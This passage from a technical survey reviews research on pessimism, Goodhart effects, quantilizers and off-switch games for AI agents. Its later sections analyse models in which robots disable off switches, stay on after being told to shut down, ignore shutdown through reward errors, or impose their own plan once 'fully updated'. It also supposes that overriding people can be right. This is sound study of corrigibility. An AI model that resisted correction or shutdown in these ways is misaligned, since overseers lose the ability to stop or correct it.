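In *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from records and can't gather more data, ordinary statistical noise can have much the same effect as the imaginary opponent discussed so far. Suppose a robot has walked one route 100 times and 20 other routes once each. The first route has a true value of 0.5 per walk and the others have a true value of 0. Each walk's reward varies around its route's true value with a standard deviation of 1. Every route's average reward is an unbiased estimate of its value. But at least one of the 20 single walks almost always went very well by luck, so a robot that picks the route with the highest average chooses the right one only about one time in a thousand.

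*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this problem *spurious correlation*, because the errors that make a plan look good also affect whether it is chosen. The paper's remedy is to subtract a margin of error from each estimate before choosing. If the robot subtracts three standard errors, which is 0.3 for the first route and 3 for each of the others, it picks the right route more than 98 percent of the time.

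For a single decision, the guarantee takes three steps. Suppose the margins are wide enough to cover every error.

- The chosen plan's true value is at least its estimate minus its margin.
- That figure is at least as high as the best plan's estimate minus the best plan's margin, because the agent chose the plan with the highest such figure.
- The best plan's estimate minus its margin is at least its true value minus twice the margin.

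The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin on the best plan, however little it knows about the others. Jin and colleagues prove the same for decisions over many steps, where the bound adds up the margins along the path the best policy would take. For one widely studied class of problems, they show that no method can do much better in the worst case.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a similar result for rewards that are learned from people's comparisons instead of observed directly. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The usual method finds the weights that best fit the comparisons, then picks the policy that maximizes the resulting reward. The pessimistic method keeps every set of weights that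 fits nearly as well and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. This is the worst-case rule from the first section, applied to the candidate rewards that fit the comparisons well enough.

In one of their examples, with only four actions, the usual method has an expected loss of at least 0.1 however many comparisons it gets. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the loss.

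The general guarantee depends on a *coverage condition*. The comparisons must provide enough information about the features that distinguish the best policy from a reference point, which the designer chooses. If people have compared only walks along the known path, the data contain nothing about the weight on trampled nests. If the shortcut is actually the best plan, the bound on the robot's loss is then infinite. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, which gives a weaker guarantee that the robot will do nearly as well as any policy the comparisons cover. Here that means the known path, which is 6 points worse than the shortcut if H1 is true.

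The reference point is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common combination of features in the data as the reference point. They also offer their analysis as a justification for the common practice of penalizing a language model during training for moving far from its original behavior.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) shows that valid margins for each action are not enough when the outcome depends on the action, as in choosing a patient's treatment. For each action the agent has a set of likely outcomes, and it picks the action whose worst likely outcome is best. Suppose there are ten actions and each set contains the real outcome 90 percent of the time. The agent is more likely to pick an action if its set fails by being too optimistic, so if the failures are independent and always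 of this kind, the agent could rely on a failed set as often as 65 percent of the time.

Zheng and Jin require the sets to contain the outcome of the action the agent chooses. They prove that the worst-case rule is then the best response to everything the agent doesn't know about the distribution of outcomes, and they show how to construct such sets from data. In an experiment with real email marketing, their method led to better decisions than existing ones. The agent aims for a result it will reach with a chosen probability, so the method, like value at risk, doesn't account for how bad the remaining cases are.

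### When pessimism has no advantage

Pessimism does well with the 21 routes because the route the robot knows best is also the best one. If the 20 rarely walked routes were each worth 1 instead, a robot that picks the highest average would almost always choose one of them, while the pessimistic robot would stay on the familiar route, worth 0.5, about three times in four.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) makes this point more generally. It considers rules that score each action by its average plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A rule is *minimax optimal* if no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. The paper proves that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules can all come within a small logarithmic factor of this standard, and concludes that the standard is too weak to distinguish between them.

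The case for pessimism therefore depends on the belief that the records cover good options better than bad ones. This is often reasonable when the records come from people, who have usually tried sensible options and avoided dangerous ones. It is less reasonable when those people have kept doing the same thing out of habit.

An agent with the right prior doesn't need to be pessimistic. Suppose the robot knows that the true values of such routes are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. It then lowers an average of 0.5 over 100 walks to 0.45, and a score of 2 from a single walk to 0.17. So it picks the familiar route without subtracting anything for risk. Demski accepts that maximizing expected reward is the best rule whenever the true reward function is a random draw from the agent's distribution. But if the robot wrongly assumed a standard deviation of 10, it would leave the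 score of 2 almost unchanged and repeat the original mistake.

Bengio and colleagues ran an experiment that fits this result. An agent chooses among ten slot machines, each with ten visible features. A machine's average reward is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent starts by giving every possible list equal probability, and this prior is correct because the experimenters drew the lists uniformly at random. They compared their cautious guardrail with one that averages the probability of harm over the posterior, in 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds.

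With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values it performed much like the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. Many agents died even with a guardrail that had access to the hidden list when it allowed a 10 percent chance of an explosion in each round, because over 25 rounds that gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

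## Theorems about optimizing an imperfect proxy

Any method of combining candidate objectives gives the agent one score for each plan. That score is a proxy for the plan's true value, so the agent is exposed to Goodhart effects. How much true value it loses to these effects depends mainly on how large the proxy's errors can be, how often large errors occur, and whether they tend to occur in bad plans.

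### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the mildest form of the problem. Suppose three options each have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each one with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

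The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

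The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If the true values of such options are themselves normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1, the analyst should halve every estimate. With a correct prior, the expected disappointment is zero:

- An option's revised estimate is its expected true value, given all the raw estimates.
- The analyst's choice depends only on the raw estimates, so the fact that an option won is no further evidence about it.
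- The winner's revised estimate is therefore still its expected true value.

If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, this correction lowers the analyst's expectations without changing the choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others, as with the robot's 21 routes in the previous section. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. These nine labels vary about as much as the dice alone would make them vary, so the nine boxes probably all hold about the same number of coins. Someone who works this out will adjust all nine estimates to nearly their average, 48.6, and take the box labelled 50, which is the better choice because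 the other boxes hold 45 coins each.

This person takes the safer box only to get more coins on average. The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to correct estimates, but it doesn't by itself support risk aversion. The correction needs a prior, and another reader doubts that anyone would know which one to use. If the prior is too spread out, the curse returns, as it did with the robot's routes.

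### How large errors spoil high scores

If true values and errors are both normally distributed, and the errors have the same variance for every action, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value. But in an example from the *AISC team report*, some actions have much larger errors than others, and at very high proxy scores the expected true value falls back toward the average of all actions.

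A simpler version shows how sharp the fall can be. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for nine actions in ten and 5 for the rest, and the agent can't tell which actions are which.

| Proxy score | Chance that the action is a reliable one | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 79% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 57% | 1.42 |
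| 4 | 8% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.20 |

A score of 5 is ordinary for an unreliable action and almost impossible for a reliable one, so it is mostly evidence that the action is unreliable. An agent that knows these figures will maximize expected value by choosing an action that scores about 2.5.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study much stronger optimization in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is now the true value and X is the error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. It is *light-tailed* if that probability falls at least exponentially fast, as it does for a normal distribution.

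Their main application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to maximize a reward function learned from people's judgments. Developers usually add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model's new behavior and its original behavior, hoping to keep the model where the learned reward is accurate.

A KL penalty can't do this when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x above 1. The original model then produces errors above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new policy that produces them in 1 percent of its answers, and otherwise behaves the same, gains an average of 15 points of proxy reward at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead produced errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, it would gain the same 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.0003. With normal errors of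 standard deviation 1, gaining 15 points from errors alone would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy always has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original policy as small as you like. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy's average true value is about the same as the original's, because it almost always behaves the same way. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, though the name overstates the result, since optimization leaves the true value almost unchanged. They also point out that these policies are one of many families with high scores, so training may not find them.

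If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and true values have no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit as the developers weaken the penalty. In that case, the developers should optimize the proxy hard.

The independence assumption is important because, without it, a proxy can become worse to optimize when it becomes more accurate about the best actions. Suppose true values are normal with standard deviation 1. Actions worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with standard deviation 2, and the proxy is exactly right about all the others. If all actions had errors of that size, selecting for higher and higher proxy scores would raise the average true value without limit. With the more accurate proxy, the selected actions are almost never worth more than 1, because errors no longer raise the scores of the best actions. A score of 10 could come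 from an action worth 10, but a mediocre action with a large error is far more likely. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, which doesn't affect their point.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One model's scores on 16,000 answers written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13. The rewards therefore seem light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Yet earlier experiments by Leo Gao and others found that training hard against a learned reward eventually lowers the true one. Kwa and colleagues think the best explanation is that errors depend on true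 value, and they conclude that a KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Capping the proxy reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward will ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

These results describe a proxy by the distribution of its errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a proxy geometrically, in *Markov decision processes*, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

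As in Ramachandran and Amir's proof, a policy's value is the sum, over all pairs of a state and an action, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so. A policy is therefore a point in a space with one dimension for each pair. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

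Suppose the true reward's direction is 60 degrees from the proxy's. Inside the solid, the agent can move in the proxy's direction, and each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy reward and 0.5 to the true reward. When the agent reaches a face, it has to slide along that face. If this turns it 45 degrees further from the true reward's direction, each additional unit adds 0.71 to the proxy reward and subtracts 0.26 from the true reward.

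Suppose the agent doesn't know the true direction but knows that it is within an angle θ of the proxy. If the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, the true direction could be as much as φ + θ away from its path, so the true reward is certain to rise only while φ + θ is less than 90 degrees. The agent should therefore stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector, a rule it can apply without knowing the true direction. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87, so the agent stops at the face. If it knew that the angle was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.5 and it could safely continue.

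Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy reached during training, if the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance keeps shrinking. The worst case is over all reward functions of a given length within an angle θ of the proxy. This applies the worst-case rule from the first section to a cone of candidate reward functions.

They also find the policy with the best worst-case reward among all policies, including those that training would not pass through. If *a* is the component of a policy's position along the proxy's direction and *b* is the component perpendicular to it, the policy's lowest reward in the cone is proportional to *a* cos θ − *b* sin θ. The agent should therefore maximize *a* − *b* tan θ. Less trust in the proxy means a larger θ, which increases the penalty for moving in directions that the proxy doesn't reward.

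In experiments on small grids, trees and random environments, they optimized proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. In 19.3 percent of cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses are large because the agent stops as soon as one reward function in the cone would start to fall, even though most of the others would still rise. If the designers set θ too low, the true reward may lie outside the cone, and the agent may lose as much as if it had never stopped.

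### Proxies that work for ordinary behavior

An angle is hard to estimate for most real objectives. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it goes together with what they want in the behavior they have seen. They measure this by the correlation r between proxy and true reward under some *base policy*. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But self-driving cars that maximized average speed in a traffic simulator blocked the highway's on-ramps, so the cars already on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps were stuck.

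Their theorem bounds how much true reward a new policy gains over the base policy. It measures each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

Here χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is one less than the average ratio of a state-action pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy, where the average is taken under the new policy.

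The bound comes from splitting the proxy reward into r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. Changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

Consider an agent that makes a single decision by picking at random from the fraction q of the base policy's actions with the highest proxy scores. Its χ² is 1/q − 1. If r is 0.8 and proxy scores are normal, the theorem gives:

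| Fraction q | Gain in proxy reward | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | at least 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | at least 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | at least 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | no worse than −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | no worse than −4.1 |

The guarantee is best at a moderate amount of optimization. It requires only that the rewards have finite variance, so it also covers many heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, the policy that produced errors above 1,000 in 1 percent of its answers had a KL divergence of just 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

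Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing χ² instead of KL divergence. They also recommend comparing how often policies reach each situation, because comparing only their choices within each situation can miss large differences. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy but led to very different blood sugar levels. The proxy in this simulation put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy's true reward, in thousands of points, was −73. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty reduced the true reward to −599. With the usual KL penalty it was −73, and with the recommended penalty it was −48.

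These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward among those the researchers tried. A designer who can't measure true reward can't choose the strength this way and would have to estimate r instead. The theorem also doesn't imply that a policy with a guaranteed gain above zero exists.

### Quantilizers

The agent in the last table is a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It needs a proxy and a *trusted distribution* of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how often they would take them. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 its choice approaches the highest-scoring action in the distribution.

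MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives its main guarantee. If actions can do harm that the proxy leaves out, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, because it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For example, if people take an action with a hidden harm of 1,000 once in 10,000 times, its expected harm is 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises this to at most 1, while a maximizer may choose the action every time, raising it to 1,000. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected proxy score.

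The guarantee weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each step of a long task separately. With q = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, so the agent could routinely take a six-step sequence that people take once in a million times.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows how much the kind of error in the proxy matters. It assumes that the true reward is the proxy plus a hidden part, and that people's demonstrations lose at most k from the hidden part on average.

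- If the hidden part can be arbitrarily bad but never good, a quantilizer loses at most k/q from it. Quantilizing with a suitable q has the best guarantee.
- If the hidden part can never be worse than some fixed amount, either maximizing the proxy or imitating people has the best guarantee.
- If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. People's habits may combine hidden harms with hidden benefits that make up for them, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and drop the benefits.

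Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, training them to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In all three games, the quantilizers got more true reward than agents that maximized the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the pinball game, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. For larger systems, an author at Forethought considers how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

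### The worst case that a quantilizer guards against

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post on LessWrong, explains how quantilizers, which choose at random using a single proxy, are related to worst-case rules. An *infrafunction* is a set of utility functions, and the agent scores each probability distribution over actions by its lowest expected utility across the set. A random choice can then score higher than any single action, as the coin flip between plans A and B did in the section on axioms.

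Suppose the agent knows only that the proxy's absolute error, averaged over the trusted distribution, is at most ε. An opponent who can place the errors anywhere within this limit does the most damage by concentrating them on the actions whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If the agent has multiplied no action's probability by more than 1/q, it loses at most ε/q. For any given q, the best plan is to choose from the top fraction q, as a quantilizer does.

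The size of the error also determines q. If proxy scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and ε is 0.1, the agent gets the best worst-case score by picking from the top 18 percent. If ε is 0.01, it should pick from the top 2.6 percent.

Other assumptions about the error lead to other limits on optimization:

| What the agent assumes about the proxy's error on the trusted distribution | What has the best worst case |
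|---|---|
| It is at most ε for every action | Choose the highest-scoring action |
| The average of exp(error/β) is at most 1 | Maximize the proxy minus β times the KL divergence |
| The average squared error is at most ε² | Choose among actions above a threshold, weighting each by how far it exceeds the threshold |
| The average absolute error is at most ε | Quantilize |

The post proves three of these results. The KL result follows from the formula for the entropic rule in the previous section, with the opponent changing the scores instead of the probabilities. The KL result also explains Kwa and colleagues' theorem. If an error has a heavy upper tail, the average of exp(error/β) is infinite for every β, so the assumption behind a KL penalty is false no matter how strong the penalty is. The penalty for squared errors is ε × √(1 + χ²), which is nearly the same as Laidlaw and colleagues'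 penalty.

The post is mainly a reply to an old objection to quantilizers. An agent with a single utility function never does better by choosing at random than by taking its best action, so if it could rewrite its own program, it would have a reason to remove the randomness. An agent with a suitable infrafunction, however, has a reason to keep the randomness. But to remain consistent as it learns, it has to take into account what it would have done in situations that never arose, which is a version of the requirement that a cautious agent keep to a plan it made at the start.

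One commenter objects that the result depends mostly on the assumed bound on the error. If the bound holds, a plan to build a dangerous maximizer must already be very rare in the trusted distribution, and an ordinary quantilizer will seldom choose it. The hard part is finding a distribution for which the bound holds. Building a powerful optimizer is an effective way to score highly on almost any proxy, so such plans could make up most of the top fraction of a broad distribution.

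### Two kinds of caution

Risk aversion over the posterior lowers a plan's score when its value varies across candidate objectives, while a limit on optimization lowers it when the plan is rare in trusted behavior, even if the plan does well under every candidate. Both can be worst-case rules, and they coincide in Karwowski and colleagues' theorem, where stopping early gives the best worst-case result on the agent's training path over a set of candidate objectives. For a quantilizer, though, the set contains every utility function within a certain average distance of the proxy, including functions nobody has thought of or given a probability.

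Risk aversion over the posterior works well when the candidate objectives have different errors. Suppose an agent has five candidates, each equal to the true value plus an independent error that exceeds 100 for one plan in a thousand. About one plan in 200 has at least one error that large, which raises its average score by at least 20 if the other four errors are near zero. Under the worst-case rule, which uses the lowest of the five scores, a plan's score is too high by more than 100 only if all five errors are that large, which happens for one plan in 10¹⁵. But the lowest of five heavy-tailed errors can still be heavy-tailed. If each candidate's chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the chance that all five exceed x falls in proportion to 1/x¹⁵. This is still slower than an exponential, so a KL penalty would still fail under unlimited optimization.

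Risk aversion doesn't help if all the candidate objectives ignore the nests. But a quantilizer whose base distribution comes from people who never left the path will still stay on it, because the shortcut isn't among the actions it can choose. It would stay on the path even if it were 99.9 percent sure that nobody minded the shortcut, while the entropic rule with θ = 0.022 would allow the shortcut in that case.

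## Game models of human correction

If an agent's candidate objectives all leave out the nests, it can't discover the mistake by itself, but people who see it heading toward the birds can still stop it, provided it lets them. An agent is *corrigible* if it will let people correct it or switch it off. The last of the five reasons for risk aversion is the hope that caution will make an agent more corrigible. Researchers have studied the link between uncertainty and corrigibility using simple games in which a person and an agent each choose a move and share the result.

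### The off-switch game

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised, a robot has a plan that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- *Act.* It carries out the plan without giving the person a chance to object. The result is worth U.
- *Switch itself off.* The result is worth 0.
- *Wait.* It announces the plan and leaves the decision to the person. The result is worth U if the person allows the plan and 0 if the person switches the robot off.

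The robot aims to get the best result for the person. A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse for the person than the robot acting or switching itself off.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that waiting is never a mistake, and that it has the highest expected value if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of the expected gain from good plans, which the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the expected loss from bad plans, which it would risk by acting. If the plan is the shortcut and being off is the same as staying still, U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. Acting is then worth 6 and waiting is worth 9, because the person prevents an expected loss of 3. The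 reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on free information, because the person's choice reveals whether U is positive.

This result doesn't need risk aversion, since a robot that maximizes expected reward already waits. Risk aversion can't reverse it either, because waiting does at least as well as the other options under every candidate objective. But the worst-case rule weakens the result. Under that rule, waiting is worth 0, because in the worst case the person switches the robot off, and that is also what the robot gets by switching itself off. The robot is therefore indifferent between the two and may switch itself off without ever proposing the plan.

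The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain. Suppose its beliefs about U are normally distributed with a mean of 6. Waiting has an advantage of 2.4 over acting if the standard deviation is 12, but only 0.03 if it is 3, which a small inconvenience could outweigh.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot less certain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait, but beyond a point it made the robot less useful. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

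### When answers cost something or may be wrong

The theorem assumes that the game has a single round, that the person never errs and that consulting the person has no downside. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that relaxing any one of these assumptions can make the robot stop deferring. The robot's attitude to risk then starts to matter.

Asking takes up the human's attention, which in the first section's example lowers the robot's score by 1, leaving 9 under H1 and 3 under H2. A robot that maximizes expected reward still asks, because its expected score of 8.4 is higher than any other option gives. A robot that uses the worst-case rule does not ask, because 3 is less than the 4 it gets on the known path. It turns down a 90 percent chance of gaining 5 points to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing 1. For α above 0.1, asking has a CVaR of 9 − 0.6/α, so a robot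 that uses CVaR asks only if α is above 0.12. A robot that uses the entropic rule declines to ask only if θ is above 2.3, about a hundred times the value at which it gives up the shortcut.

Moderate risk aversion has the opposite effect. The following table gives the most points the robot would give up for a reliable answer.

| CVaR level α | Best plan without asking | Highest price for an answer |
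|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected reward) | New terrain | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | New terrain | 4.25 |
| 0.67 | Either route | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | Known path | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | Known path | 3.0 |
| 0.12 | Known path | 1.0 |
| 0.1 or less | Known path | 0 |

A little caution makes crossing without an answer look worse, so the answer becomes more valuable. With more caution, asking looks less worthwhile, because the robot already plans to take the known path and gives most weight to the case in which people say no, where asking would be wasted. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids this problem because it applies the worst-case rule to its own plans but not to its mentor's.

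Human error has a similar effect. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) calculate the value of waiting, given any beliefs the robot may have and any rate of human error. This value is the expected gain from good plans that the person allows, minus the expected loss from bad plans that the person allows by mistake. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 3e, or 9 − 12e, to the robot with the shortcut. Acting is worth 6, so a robot that maximizes expected reward waits only if the person chooses wrongly less than 25 percent of the time.

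Overriding people can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a designer may still want the robot to tolerate more human mistakes than this reasoning allows, especially if the robot could be overconfident about its plan.

Moderate risk aversion makes the robot more tolerant of human error. Suppose the robot averages over human errors within each hypothesis and then applies CVaR across the two hypotheses. At α = 0.4, it waits as long as people choose wrongly less than 50 percent of the time. The limit falls back to 25 percent at α = 0.2 and to zero at α = 0.1. If the robot doesn't trust people's judgment enough to wait, it takes the shortcut without their permission when α is above 0.4 and switches itself off when α is below 0.4.

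### The certain option may not be the off switch

Risk aversion helped in that example because being off scored 0 under both hypotheses. A risk-averse agent favors an option whose score it is certain of, and that option may be continuing its task.

Suppose the robot is carrying a parcel along the known path and is unsure whether the parcel is urgent. Finishing the trip scores 4 either way. With probability 0.9, people don't mind a late parcel and have a better use for the robot, so switching it off scores 8. With probability 0.1, the parcel is urgent and switching the robot off scores −30. People always press the switch in the first case, and in the second they press it by mistake one time in ten.

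| The robot's choice | Parcel not urgent (0.9) | Parcel urgent (0.1) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch working | 8 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| Disable the switch | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward leaves the switch alone. A robot that follows the worst-case rule compares 0.6 with 4 and disables the switch, as does one that uses CVaR at any level below 0.185. The cautious robots resist correction here because they give more weight to the outcome in which people stop them by mistake.

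A robot that switches off also loses the chance to do anything useful later. In Freedman and Gleave's version with 100 rounds, the robot proposes a plan in the first round and the person tells it to switch off. The robot concludes that the plan was bad but that another might be good, so it stays on, does nothing for a round and then makes a new proposal. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a second plan worth 1 point per round exists, staying on has an expected value of 9.9 points.

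Risk aversion can correct this behavior. At any level up to 0.9, the CVaR of staying on is 0, the same as switching off, so even a small penalty for asking would make the robot obey. But Freedman and Gleave propose a simpler remedy, letting the person answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "switch off". A person who rejects one plan but wants to hear others can then say "wait", so a robot told to switch off has nothing to gain by staying on. Freedman and Gleave also point out that the disobedient robot only pauses and asks again, and doesn't carry out the rejected plan.

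### Errors that every candidate shares

Theorem 1 also assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when they are wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which an agent tries to maximize a person's reward function while learning what it is. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe path and a risky one. The person is equally likely to have either of two sets of preferences, A or B. In one game in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot misjudge the risky path.

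| | Under preferences A | Under preferences B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 1 |
| Risky path, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky path, as the faulty robot scores it | 2 | 54 |
| Switching off | 0 | 0 |

The faulty robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, but this doesn't affect its choice because it scores the risky path highest in both cases. It takes that path whatever the person orders and ignores an order to switch off on the way. This loses 50 points in one game in twenty. Since no game can yield more than 2 points, the expected result is negative whatever the person does.

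Risk aversion doesn't change the faulty robot's choice. The lowest score it gives the risky path is 2, against 1 for the safe path and 0 for switching off, so it picks the risky path even under the worst-case rule. A wider set of candidates would work much better. Suppose the robot assigned a 10 percent probability to the sign being reversed. If people give a random order one time in a hundred, an order to take the safe path would raise the probability that the risky path is worth −50 from 5 percent to about 91 percent. The robot would then obey, even if it were maximizing expected reward.

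Carey considers several ways of making the robot shut down despite its error:

- *Force it to obey the button.* The person first orders the safe path and then, if the robot goes the wrong way, orders it to switch off. This yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can go around the place where the button works, the faulty robot will do so.
- *Offer a large reward for shutting down.* The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does a working one, and nobody gets anything done.
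- *Pay the robot exactly what it would have earned by continuing.* This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, and fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't rely on a correct prior and a correct reward function, because people need it most when the rest of the system has gone wrong. In the excerpts MIRI published with its summary of the paper, Carey instead suggests a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove and a slight incentive to keep. Carey leaves open the problem of how to give a learning agent those incentives.

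### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Researchers at MIRI have raised a related objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent defers to people because they know something about its objective that it doesn't, so it loses this reason to defer once it has learned everything it can from them. An agent that expects to reach this point may also avoid being switched off before then, so that it can finish learning and act on what it learned.

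Suppose an agent considers three objectives equally likely, and no plan does well under more than one of them. People know which objective is true, but they are less capable than the agent.

| Option | Lowest score across the three objectives | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Act now on one guess | 0 | 0.33 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the true objective | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stay on, learn from people, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 |

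The agent would shut down if it had only the first two options, but with the third available, it stays on even if people want it off. The worst-case rule gives the same ranking, because an agent that expects to learn the true objective also expects a good result whatever that objective is.

Perhaps no observation can distinguish two of the agent's possible objectives, so some of its uncertainty will never go away. A risk-averse agent would then look for a plan that does tolerably well under both. If people could find a plan that scores 0.6 under each, a more capable agent could probably find one that scores 0.7 under each, and it would prefer its own plan. In this case, risk aversion affects which plan the agent imposes on people, but it doesn't make the agent leave the choice to them.

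None of this matters much if the true objective is among the candidates and the agent learns it correctly, because people would then want it to go ahead. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a case where the true objective is missing, in which an AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. Its makers believe they have programmed it to pursue their preferences, but it is unsure only about the color, so it has no reason to listen to people about anything else, including whether to make paperclips.

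A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post traces the problem to misspecification. An agent can cope with irrational people if it knows exactly how they are irrational, but not if its model of how they act on their values is wrong. The commenter adds that these agents let people correct what the agents believe about the objective, but not how they learn it.

### When the agent knows things that people don't

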